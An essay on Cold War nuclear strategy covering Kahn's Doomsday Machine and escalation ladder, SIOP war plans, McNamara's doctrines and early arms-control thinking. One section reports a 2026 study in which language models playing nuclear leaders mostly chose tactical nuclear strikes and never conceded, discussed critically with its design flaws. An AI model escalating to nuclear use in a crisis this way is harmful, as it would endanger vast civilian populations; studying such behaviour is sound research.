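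The estimates drew on a civil defence study that RAND had paid for with its own money. In *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959), Kahn summarised its conclusion that a thermonuclear war would be an unprecedented catastrophe in some ways, but still a limited one. He argued that if the fifty or so largest urban areas in the United States were destroyed, the rest of the country could rebuild them. Like Wohlstetter, he cited the Soviet recovery from the Second World War. By his account, the Soviet Union lost about a third of its wealth and replaced it in six years.

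Cheap shelters could save many people outside the blast zones because fallout decays quickly. As a rule of thumb, radiation falls to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. In an area that is deadly after one hour, radiation drops to a tenth of that level after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. People who spend those two weeks in a good basement with food and water avoid most of the dose. Kahn proposed an initial programme of about $500 million for radiation meters, shelter in existing buildings and planning.

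The economist Jack Hirshleifer agreed with Kahn about recovery. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of privation but found no historical reason for pessimism about the eventual outcome. A later study for Congress, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, identified organisation as the worst difficulty. People would not go to work if looters might empty their homes, and they would not work for long without a form of payment they trusted. A weakened government might be unable to provide that protection or a trusted form of payment. The Cato Institute's *social economic effects nuclear war* argues more broadly that estimates have greatly understated the damage to society.

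Kahn's historical comparison is weak on this point. The Soviet Union lost its factories over years, while it still had a working government, unoccupied territory and allies sending supplies. A nuclear attack could destroy the equivalent in a day. In 1983, the year Kahn died, a group of scientists warned that smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests, a danger missing from his table. Scientists still disagree about how severe the effect would be. Countries have survived disasters on the scale of those in the table's upper rows, but the lower rows are little more than guesses. Kahn's general point, that ten million deaths are far better than a hundred million, does not depend on the number of years in the second column.

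### The Doomsday Machine

Kahn argued that a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He then imagined a device that had nearly all of these properties.

In the passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn supposed that for $10 billion the United States could build a device able to kill everyone on earth. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to sensors across the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded in the United States, the computer would set it off. No enemy could destroy the machine first or hope that a president would lose his nerve, and it would cost less than a quarter of annual US military spending. Apart from the chance of a coding error, it looked like the ideal Type I deterrent.

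A variant, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, would cover the other types. The United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected any of them. Kahn expected the Soviets to build their own machine and publish their own list, and each list would presumably begin by forbidding the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

The machine can't be controlled. It makes deterrence as likely as possible to work, but if deterrence fails, it kills everyone and nobody can intervene. Kahn thought it would be unacceptable even without the computer, because no government would pay billions to give a few people that power over the world. He had once worried that some colonel would draw up an official requirement for the device. To his surprise, everyone he described it to rejected it.

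Kahn's real target was what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, an arrangement in which any attack automatically leads each side to destroy the other. Many people horrified by the Doomsday Machine accepted the pact as sound policy. Kahn saw only a modest difference between the two, which was that the pact would kill you with the enemy's weapons rather than your own. He thought the pact was more dangerous because it no longer seemed bizarre.

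This is a strong argument against a policy whose only response is all-out retaliation. It is weaker against mutual assured destruction as a condition, because two countries may be able to destroy each other while their leaders can still choose how to respond. Kahn had invented the doomsday machine to show why nobody should want one. Stanley Kubrick borrowed it for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build one but have not yet announced it, so it deters nobody. Kahn was one model for the title character, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*.

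### Forty-four rungs

In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn set out the choices between surrender and annihilation as an escalation ladder of forty-four rungs in seven groups. He separated the groups with thresholds, limits that both sides could recognise and might hesitate to cross.

| Group | One of its rungs | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 2. Political, economic and diplomatic gestures | Don't rock the boat |
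| Traditional crises | 6. Significant mobilization | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 12. Large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21. Local nuclear war, as an example | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26. Demonstration attack on the enemy's interior | Central war |
| Military central wars | 36. Constrained disarming attack | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 44. Spasm or insensate war | None |

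"Central sanctuary" refers to the homelands of the two great powers, which might be spared attack even while the powers used nuclear weapons elsewhere. The demonstration strike that Schelling had discussed in 1961 belongs on rung 26 of Kahn's escalation ladder, the first rung where a homeland is attacked. On rung 44, leaders fire everything they have.

Kahn did not expect a war to escalate through every rung in order. He called the ladder a "scenario generator" in the passage reproduced in Baloogan Campaign's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, and compared it to a department store in which a lift stops at seven floors with several options on each. He wanted planners to notice that many paths led from a crisis towards all-out war, and that a government could stop on any of them.

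A side has escalation dominance when it holds a marked advantage on some part of the ladder and its opponent cannot gain by moving higher. The Soviets dominated conventional fighting around Berlin, for example, but the United States might hope to discourage them from using that strength if it held the advantage at the next level up. In a book published after his death, Kahn argued that American forces should make Soviet leaders always prefer conciliation to further escalation. Meeting that standard would take much more than the ability to destroy Soviet cities. The two sides cannot both meet it at once, so if both adopt it, neither has an obvious point at which to stop building.

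Nitze had already doubted that anyone would escalate one step at a time. Kahn conceded that no one knew how likely things were to go wrong. But he thought leaders would be extremely cautious after a first nuclear explosion if they reliably controlled their forces and both sides understood limited responses. He expected uncontrolled escalation to be more likely after the second or third use, once the custom of not using nuclear weapons had worn away. He wrote that breaking that custom for tactical convenience would be extremely short-sighted.

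As evidence that people could learn restraint, Kahn described how lecture audiences thought the president should respond if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. Around 1960, most wanted him to retaliate massively without further communication. By 1965, the overwhelming majority wanted him to use the hot line to Moscow, which had opened in 1963. This shows that opinion had changed among educated Americans who were in no danger when they answered. It is little evidence of how Soviet leaders would have reacted, since they might have seen a strike on rung 26 as the start of one on rung 38.

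### The charge of mass murder

The mathematician James Newman reviewed *On Thermonuclear War* for *Scientific American* in March 1961. He accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality" and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* recounts. He also wondered whether Kahn really existed. Five years after the book came out, The New York Review of Books was still comparing Kahn to film villains.

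Much of the anger was about tone. Kahn joked in his briefings, and he wrote about radioactive food as an ordinary problem of distribution. He suggested grading the food by contamination and giving some of the worst to people over forty or fifty, most of whom would die of something else before they could develop cancer. This makes sense as a way to protect children, but readers could reasonably be disturbed that someone had worked it out for a war his own government might start.

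Kahn offered *Scientific American* an article in reply. Its editor declined, preferring to think about how to prevent nuclear war, and Kahn used the rejected article's title for his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). The book argued that such a war could be immoral, insane and hideous and still happen. Kahn thought an analyst had to set some feelings aside, since nobody can study the subject well while constantly and fully conscious of the human tragedy. He defended his numbers as the only accurate way to communicate even a rough idea. He also borrowed the physicist Leo Szilard's remark that politicians ask why someone said something, while scientists ask whether it is true.

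Some of Kahn's critics accepted part of this. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had helped start Britain's atomic bomb project, reviewed the book in *Agonising Misappraisal* (1961). He began by agreeing that people refuse to think about unpleasant facts, though the review's title suggests he didn't think Kahn had helped much.

Szilard's question does not settle the moral objection, however. A president who believes his country can recover from a nuclear war may be more willing to risk one. Kahn could hardly deny this, because Type II deterrence depends on it. He wanted Soviet leaders to think an American president might really go to war over Europe, and the surest way to persuade them was for the president to be willing to do so.

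### Shelters, limited strikes and business planning

Kahn cared more about civil defence than any other policy, but he had little success with it. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, a presidential panel that he advised, recommended spending about $25 billion on shelters, but President Eisenhower declined. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million, mainly to find and stock shelter space in existing buildings. Congress agreed, but refused most of the nearly $700 million he requested the following year. Public interest faded after the Cuban missile crisis. Switzerland, a neutral country without nuclear weapons, did eventually build shelter places for almost its whole population.

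The middle rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder resemble the limited nuclear options that American planners developed in the 1970s. The planners may not have taken the idea from Kahn, because Kaufmann and others at RAND had been working on similar ideas.

Kahn's most widely adopted method was the scenario, an invented but detailed sequence of events that a planner uses to test a policy. RAND's analysts took the word from the film industry. Kahn brought the method to the Hudson Institute, which was soon producing studies of nuclear war for the Pentagon and the Office of Civil Defense. He then applied it to economics and technology in *The Year 2000* (1967), written with Anthony Wiener. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, led by Pierre Wack, adapted it in the early 1970s. In one of their scenarios, oil producers restricted supply, as Arab producers did in 1973. Shell's planners have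 often received credit for preparing the company, but their success may make the method look more reliable than it is, because firms that prepared carefully for events that never happened get less attention.

Kahn's scenarios had a mixed record. In 1965 he imagined fifty or sixty countries acquiring nuclear weapons over a year or two in the 1980s or 1990s, but only nine countries have them today.

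### Language models on the ladder

Kahn's ladder reappeared in February 2026 in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. Payne had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

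The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's 44-rung ladder. Unlike the ladder, the list included eight kinds of concession. Payne gave each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with a limited nuclear strike at 450, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

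Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of 21. The exception was evidently GPT-5.2 playing itself, since neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
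| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its own level of violence only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 changed most with the circumstances, losing all its games against the other models without a deadline and winning six of eight with one.

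The table includes some moves the models didn't choose, because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, so only Gemini chose to start one. The scale also ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so the first column may count some threats as nuclear use.

The rules also favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Until somebody used a nuclear weapon, the strongest threats earned no more than a milder one, so the rules rewarded willingness to strike. In one scenario, the players were told that survival required "decisive nuclear action". Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring did not penalise civilian deaths. A human player who wanted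 to win might also have used nuclear weapons under these rules. The study had no human players for comparison, such as the cautious officials in Schelling's Berlin games.

Payne finds support for Kahn in how the models wrote about ladders, thresholds and escalation dominance. This is weak evidence that Kahn was right about human crises, because the models had probably learned from decades of writing that used his vocabulary. The effect of deadlines is more useful because it suggests that a model that looks restrained in one test may not be in another. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the two effects. He also cautions that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings.

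Other simulations are less alarming. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that the King's College games offer limited insight into real escalation. He gave an AI model military doctrine, historical cases and more concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and ran the scenarios hundreds of times. Nuclear use usually occurred when one side was about to lose a conventional campaign, and it mostly stayed limited. But Keay instructed the model to weigh escalation against restraint, so his results also depend partly on the design of his simulation.

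AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects that such studies assume AI would be given power that no government is likely to delegate. American law calls for a human in the loop, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to hand over the decision, and worries more about models that help officials choose targets or judge an opponent's intentions. According to AI Frontiers, leaders are unlikely to follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. That is probably true, but it offers little protection when a leader already wants to escalate and the machine recommends it.

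## Did the strategists' ideas reach the actual war plans?

In 1960, the year Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War*, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, finished the first war plan to cover all American nuclear forces. It gave the president almost none of the choices that Kahn and his colleagues were writing about. The strategists' writings, officials' public statements and the officers' war plans often differed, and an idea could gain acceptance in one without affecting the others.

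### Targets before the theory

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes American strategy in the late 1940s as aimed at winning a war rather than deterring one. Late in 1950 General Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, brought Brodie from Yale to review the target list. In Kaplan's account, Brodie asked the planners how destroying these targets would win the war, and found that they simply expected the Soviet Union to collapse. He proposed sparing some cities so that the threat to them could be used in bargaining. LeMay, whose crews would have flown the missions, wanted targets they could find, which mostly meant cities. Brodie's appointment ended in 1951, and his advice had no visible effect on the plans.

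The strategists also had no influence on massive retaliation, the best-known nuclear policy of the decade. In January 1954 Secretary of State Dulles announced that the United States would rely more on "massive retaliatory power" and less on local defence. President Eisenhower wanted to hold down military spending after the Korean War, and bombers cost less than large armies.

Kaufmann attacked massive retaliation in his 1954 essay "The Requirements of Deterrence". He argued that an enemy must believe that the United States can act, that the harm from its action would outweigh anything he could gain, and that it really would act (Li 2018, *Realistically imagining the unimaginable*). The United States had just fought for three years in Korea without using a nuclear weapon, so the last was hard to believe in any small war. Kaufmann wanted larger conventional forces, and he thought that even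 a hundred Koreas would do less harm than a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union.

The plans of Strategic Air Command (SAC) differed somewhat from what Dulles's speech suggested. The *SAC Briefing* (1954), given two months later, listed three objectives in order of priority: destroying the Soviet ability to deliver atomic weapons (Bravo), slowing Soviet armies (Romeo) and destroying war industry (Delta). SAC's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) similarly put Soviet air power first and the resources that supported the war second. But the planners intended to pursue all of these objectives. The National Security Archive, which obtained the 1956 study, found that it also listed "population" as a target in every city, including Moscow, Beijing and Warsaw.

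Officers were practising counterforce before RAND took it up. The strategists' contribution was to suggest that a country might attack the enemy's forces and leave its cities alone.

### The first integrated plan

By 1959 the Air Force, the Navy and the commanders in Europe and the Pacific all had their own nuclear plans, which often covered the same targets. The Air Force wanted SAC to take control of the Navy's new Polaris submarines, and the Navy refused. Glenn Kent, then an Air Force colonel, helped find a compromise, which he describes in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). The Navy would keep its submarines, but a joint staff in Omaha under SAC's commander would write one plan for everybody.

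The Army and Navy still objected to SAC's assumptions. They thought SAC was exaggerating how many bombers would get through and how hard Soviet factories would be to destroy, which would create a need for yet more weapons. Kent responded by presenting the plan purely as the best use of the weapons available, so it could be approved without deciding whether the damage would be too little or too much. Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last Secretary of Defense, had it approved in December 1960.

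This was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy, describes how the planners reduced more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations. Since one bomb could destroy several neighbouring installations, the planners grouped these into 1,060 aim points. The table combines the briefing with figures from Burr's *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004) and Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

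| | Alert force only | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers, missiles and other delivery systems | 1,004 | 2,244 |
| Weapons | 1,685 | 3,267 |
| Aim points | 725 | 1,060 |
| Soviet cities attacked | 199 | 295 |
| Explosive force in megatons | about 2,160 | 7,847 |
| Expected Soviet deaths | 80 million | 108 million |

The death estimates come from a June 1961 report by the Joint Chiefs. (It gives the larger figure, 108 million, as 54 per cent of the Soviet population, although it was only about half.) The full attack would also kill 104 million people in China and 2.6 million in Poland. Kaplan found a higher estimate of 285 million Soviet and Chinese dead. All of these estimates are probably too low, because the planners counted mainly blast damage and largely ignored the fires.

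The plan needed so many weapons partly because the planners demanded near certainty. If each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of reaching its target, two weapons give an 84 per cent chance that at least one arrives, and four give 97 per cent. A 75 per cent requirement therefore takes two weapons, and a 95 per cent requirement takes four, of which two or three will usually explode on the same place. SIOP-62 required 95 per cent for targets that directly threatened the United States. The planners also set the required damage very high. By their standards, destroying a city like Nagasaki would take three eighty-kiloton weapons, though a single bomb of about twenty-two kilotons had done it in 1945.

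SIOP-62 had fourteen options, but they differed mainly in how long crews had to prepare. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy he could order them to spare cities, or to spare Eastern European countries except for their air defences, but that carrying out only part of the plan would involve "certain grave risks". They had no quick way to rework the plan once a war began. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that it put all the communist countries on a single list and would attack them whether or not they had joined the war.

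Eisenhower had approved the mixture of military and urban targets in February 1960. When he heard about the resulting plan, he said it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Even the planned attack would not have disarmed the Soviet Union. In June 1961, the Joint Chiefs estimated that a US first strike would severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet strategic attack forces.

### Kaufmann's briefing

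A budget dispute gave the strategists a chance to influence the war plans. In 1959 the Navy argued that being able to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet cities was enough to deter the Soviet Union, and that 45 Polaris submarines could nearly do this. If accepted, this argument would have left little reason to buy bombers or land-based missiles. The Air Force, which received almost half the defence budget that year, needed a counterargument.

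At RAND, Kaufmann proposed that in a nuclear war, the United States should attack Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, avoid cities, and keep a protected reserve of missiles. This would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities and to end the war while they still had something to lose. Wohlstetter and Rowen had raised the question of whether to target cities or military forces in 1959, in a critique of "minimum deterrence", which the Navy was promoting. General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, encouraged Kaufmann's work because the strategy would require a large force, able to find and destroy hundreds of military targets.

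Strategic Air Command (SAC) was less interested in the restraint. According to Kaplan, when Kaufmann briefed its commander, General Thomas Power, Power could not see why anyone would want to hold back. He said that if two Americans and one Russian were left alive at the end of the war, the United States would have won.

On 10 February 1961 Kaufmann gave the briefing to Robert McNamara, who had been Secretary of Defense for three weeks. McNamara had come from the Ford Motor Company and knew little about nuclear weapons. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that Hitch, Enthoven and Henry Rowen, all from RAND, "quickly brought me up to speed". He had also seen SIOP-62, which appalled him. Kaufmann offered an alternative, and McNamara adopted it as the basis for a new plan.

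In May 1961 the Joint Chiefs sent their commanders a memorandum that Daniel Ellsberg had drafted. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, calls it one of the first high-level attempts by McNamara's Pentagon to change the war plan. The Chiefs then wrote new guidance that divided the work into three tasks:

1. Destroy Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces.
2. Destroy other military forces away from cities.
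3. Destroy cities and industry, together with the military forces and government centres located there.

The planners in Omaha combined these tasks into five attack options. Two were for striking first after unmistakable warning that an attack was coming, and three were for responding once an attack was under way. The new plan, SIOP-63, incorporated Kaufmann's idea and included a strategic reserve for later use. It took effect on 1 August 1962, about eighteen months after his briefing.

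But the options were still enormous. One insider later described the plan as "five choices for massive retaliation". The guidance required a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to each nuclear site, which meant several weapons per site. If the president ordered attacks on cities, the strikes had to do significant damage to 70 per cent of the floor space in the hundred largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area.

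The planners also had two sound objections to the theory itself. Nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would follow the American example and spare cities. And a president could choose among options during a war only if his orders got through, but the communications he depended on would probably not survive the first attack. McNamara accepted the second objection. In 1962 he had no command system that could survive an attack, though the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* records that he repeatedly said he wanted one.

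### The speech at Ann Arbor

McNamara explained the new strategy to NATO ministers in secret in May 1962. In June he gave much the same speech, without the classified figures, at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. McNamara (1962) said in *The No-Cities Doctrine* that the main military objective in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population".

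Schelling thought this was a rare case of a government announcing a new strategic idea before the public had debated it. He separated two arguments that people were treating as one, that attacking the enemy's forces would protect American cities and that enemy cities were worth more as hostages than as ruins. In the extracts from *Arms and Influence* in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), he points out that the two could conflict. Bargaining over cities would work best if the enemy understood what was happening and kept control of his forces. A large attack on those forces would be noisy and confusing, might cut his leaders off from their troops, and would press him to use his remaining weapons before he lost them.

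Almost nobody liked the speech. Peace campaigners accused McNamara of making nuclear war acceptable, and some officers thought he was making it look too mild to deter anyone. European governments had wanted an attack on them to trigger an automatic and complete American response, because they thought that threat was less likely to be tested. The French also objected because McNamara had criticized small independent nuclear forces like the one they were building. An American president who spared Soviet cities to hold them hostage would lose that leverage if France bombed them. In WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*, McNamara recalled that it took five years to persuade NATO to accept the related policy of delaying any use of nuclear weapons in Europe.

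The reaction in Moscow was hostile too. According to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Americans were trying to get people used to the idea of nuclear war. The Soviet Union had little reason to accept the offer. It had far fewer missiles, so it would lose a contest in which each side attacked the other's forces, and a strategy of destroying missiles works best for whoever fires first. Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War said they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis and had thought they needed the option of striking before it came. The SIOP contained the same option for the same reason. Schelling had described a similar situation in his work on surprise attack.

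Schelling hoped that Soviet leaders were only pretending to reject restraint and would reconsider on the brink of war, but nothing in the record confirms either.

### A percentage for the budget

The Air Force liked the half of the strategy that called for destroying Soviet missiles, because every new Soviet missile was a new target and a reason to ask for more weapons. So McNamara began to look for a standard that would limit how many weapons the United States needed.

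He found it in assured destruction, which he adopted in December 1963 and announced in February 1965. The United States needed to be able to absorb a first strike and still destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry. McNamara's officials did not derive these figures from evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. They came largely from the point at which extra weapons stopped doing much extra damage. Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who both worked for McNamara, later printed the estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971):

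| One-megaton weapons delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Two hundred weapons already meet the criterion. Going from 400 to 800 raises the share of industry destroyed by one percentage point, because the first 400 have already hit the large industrial cities. Generals who asked for more missiles now had to explain what the extra missiles would achieve.

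Kent, who had moved to McNamara's Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in a study of ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. He spent most of a year examining missile defences, shelters and attacks on Soviet forces. He concluded that the Soviet Union could offset any such programme by buying more weapons, and that this would cost it less than the United States had spent on the programme. This reasoning later supported the ABM Treaty.

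Minuteman production stopped at 1,000 missiles, though earlier plans had called for as many as 2,000. The criterion gave McNamara an argument against building more, but it did not determine the size of the force he already had. The journalist David Halberstam reported that White House aides had calculated that 450 missiles would be as effective as the 950 McNamara wanted. When Kennedy asked him why he needed 950, McNamara said it was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". In 1967 McNamara said that American alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, when 400 would destroy a third of the Soviet population and half its industry.

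Assured destruction did not determine the targets either, because McNamara left SIOP-63 in place. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the plan aimed only 18 per cent of its weapons at cities and industry, and concludes that assured destruction never went into effect. General Russell Dougherty, who later commanded SAC, says much the same in the magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*: "Our philosophy has always been counterforce."

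That is right about most of the weapons, but it understates what would have happened to the cities. The Joint Staff reviewed the plan's guidance in June 1964, and *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (National Security Archive, 2018) describes one option meant to remove the Soviet Union "from the category of a major industrial power". Eighteen per cent of several thousand weapons was easily enough to do that. American forces could carry out assured destruction at any time, and the plan also gave them many other targets.

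Donald Brennan, an analyst at Kahn's Hudson Institute, disliked the doctrine of assured destruction and added "mutual" to its name so that the initials would spell MAD. The name stuck, though it describes a condition between two countries more than an American targeting policy.

### Limited options, 1974 and 1980

In 1970 President Nixon asked publicly whether a president should have no option but to destroy enemy civilians, knowing that the slaughter of Americans would follow. Kennedy had made much the same complaint eight years earlier. According to Burr, Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options. His adviser Henry Kissinger also pressed for them.

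James Schlesinger, who had directed strategic studies at RAND, became Secretary of Defense in 1973. The next year he announced a policy of small, selected strikes intended to stop a war early. He argued that a threat to destroy all of an opponent's cities was barely credible if the opponent could do the same in return. Kaufmann had made nearly the same criticism of massive retaliation twenty years earlier.

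New technology made the policy more practical than it had been in 1962. Missiles were more accurate, and during the 1970s the Air Force installed a system that let crews change a Minuteman's target in well under an hour instead of most of a day. Even so, Burr finds that decision-makers got usable limited options only in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

In July 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59). His Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, kept assured destruction as the "bedrock" of deterrence but wanted plans to attack Soviet military forces and the Soviet leadership's means of control, while holding back a large reserve. Schelling had warned in 1966 that destroying an enemy government might leave nobody able to surrender, and the new emphasis on leadership targets made his warning more pressing. Brown said the strategy was less of a departure than people claimed,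 and the history of targeting since 1954 supports his claim.

### Who was influencing whom?

Kaplan makes the strong case for the strategists' influence. He writes in American Heritage that the atmosphere at RAND gradually created a doctrine of nuclear deterrence and war-fighting, and spread the idea that RAND's way of thinking about the bomb was the only legitimate one. In a passage reproduced on AbeBooks, Brodie similarly credited civilians in general with virtually all the basic ideas about nuclear weapons, but conceded that the military had picked the targets.

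The best evidence that the strategists' ideas reached the war plans is the path of the no-cities idea. Kaufmann briefed McNamara, Ellsberg drafted the memorandum, and the Joint Chiefs wrote options that separated attacks on military forces from attacks on cities and held some weapons in reserve. General pressure for flexibility might have produced some change, but this combination recognisably came from RAND.

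David Rosenberg's 1983 article "The Origins of Overkill" is the main source for a different account, in which theory played little part. He traced the growth of the war plans to SAC's independence, its rivalry with the other services, and intelligence reports that kept adding targets. Between 1953 and 1960 the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 weapons to more than 18,000, and SIOP-62 assigned targets to a large share of the long-range ones. Eisenhower disliked the result but could not change it, even as president and a former commander of the Allied armies in Europe, so it is not surprising that a few RAND analysts could not control SAC's planning either.

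Bruce Kuklick, in *Blind Oracles* (2006), doubts the strategists' influence even on civilian leaders. He argues that officials mostly used the strategists' theories to justify decisions they had made for other reasons, as Johnson arguably did with the bombing of North Vietnam. McNamara's quick move from no-cities to assured destruction supports this view. Soviet behaviour had changed little in those eighteen months, but the Air Force's budget requests had become a problem. Demands for flexibility also came from outside RAND. General Maxwell Taylor had called for "flexible response" as Army chief of staff in 1955, when he wanted more money for ground troops.

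Kuklick's argument goes too far if it means that the ideas made no difference. McNamara wanted an alternative to SIOP-62 but did not know what it should be, and an official in that position depends on whoever has a proposal ready. Rosenberg's account is more convincing on the targets themselves. The strategists changed what secretaries of defence said and how they argued about money, and they divided the attack into parts that a president could order separately. They did much less to reduce the number of weapons that would have fallen in a war.

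The strategists' ideas had the most influence when a powerful official wanted them. Vandenberg took only a passing interest in Brodie's work, whereas General White and then McNamara supported Kaufmann's. Budget disputes also helped, but they affected which parts of an idea were adopted. The Air Force accepted Kaufmann's case for attacking Soviet forces but had little interest in his case for restraint, much as SAC had adopted the bomber-base study without sharing Wohlstetter's worries.

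Putting the strategists' ideas into the war plans also required the right equipment. In 1951 the Air Force did not know where many Soviet bases were, so it could hardly have limited a war to attacking them. By late 1961 satellites had found the missile sites, which made it possible to attack them separately. But nobody had yet built communications that would let a president direct such a war after the first exchange, and this part of the theory remained mostly unimplemented until Carter's directive made it a priority.

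## How did deterrence theory turn into arms control?

Until the late 1950s, governments that wanted to limit weapons talked about disarmament, which meant cutting the number of weapons, eventually to almost none. American and Soviet diplomats had exchanged disarmament plans since 1946 with almost no results. Around 1960, Schelling and several colleagues proposed a different aim, based on the work on surprise attack. If fear of a first strike could cause a war that neither side wanted, both sides would gain by making a first strike less useful. They could do this while remaining enemies, and possibly without giving up any weapons.

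### Six weeks in Geneva

Experts from ten countries met in Geneva in November 1958 to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. Wohlstetter advised the American delegation (Online Archive of California, *Register of the Albert J. and Roberta Wohlstetter papers*). Two months earlier, according to *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (Minshull, 1958), officials in Washington still had to decide whether the delegation could discuss limits on forces or only ways of inspecting them.

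The Americans went to Geneva to talk about inspection, while the Soviets wanted to talk about foreign bases and cuts in armed forces. According to a report in CIA files (1958), William Foster, the chief American delegate, avoided political issues and spoke of "reducing" rather than "preventing" the danger. The two sides never agreed on an agenda. *Conference at Geneva* (1958), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quotes the Soviet delegate Vassily Kuznetsov accusing the West of turning the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack", because control posts on Soviet soil would gather military information. The conference adjourned on 18 December and never resumed.

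President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee had a similar worry about inspection. Killian forwarded its memorandum in *Letter From Killian to Herter*. The committee feared that inspectors would reveal the location and readiness of American forces to an attacker, while the warning they could give in return would shrink as missiles replaced bombers. An inspection system might also produce false alarms, and a comprehensive one might need tens of thousands of staff. The committee wanted a permanent organisation to study these problems, give contracts to places such as RAND and hold conferences that could last a whole summer. It also hoped for schemes that would protect each side's retaliatory forces even when warning failed.

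The chemist George Kistiakowsky, one of the delegates, drew a more traditional lesson. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, he told Eisenhower that inspectors could not monitor missile submarines, for example, and that nuclear disarmament would be a better answer to surprise attack. By Schelling's reasoning, missile submarines already helped deter surprise attack because nobody could find them.

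### Cooperation without trust

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (1960) wrote that interest in surprise attack had led to a widespread change in thinking about arms control. Officials still listed surprise attack under disarmament, but an agreement against it protects retaliatory forces instead of abolishing them.

Governments therefore had to judge each proposal by its effect on the risk of war. They might negotiate for fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones, and an agreement might increase their spending. Schelling even saw some virtue in weapons that could destroy cities but not missiles. Such weapons make each population a hostage for its government's good behaviour and give neither side a reason to strike first.

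Schelling thought none of this required trust. He thought two governments would see their common interest more clearly if they admitted that they distrusted each other. Ancient rulers who hated one another had exchanged hostages and drunk wine from the same glass.

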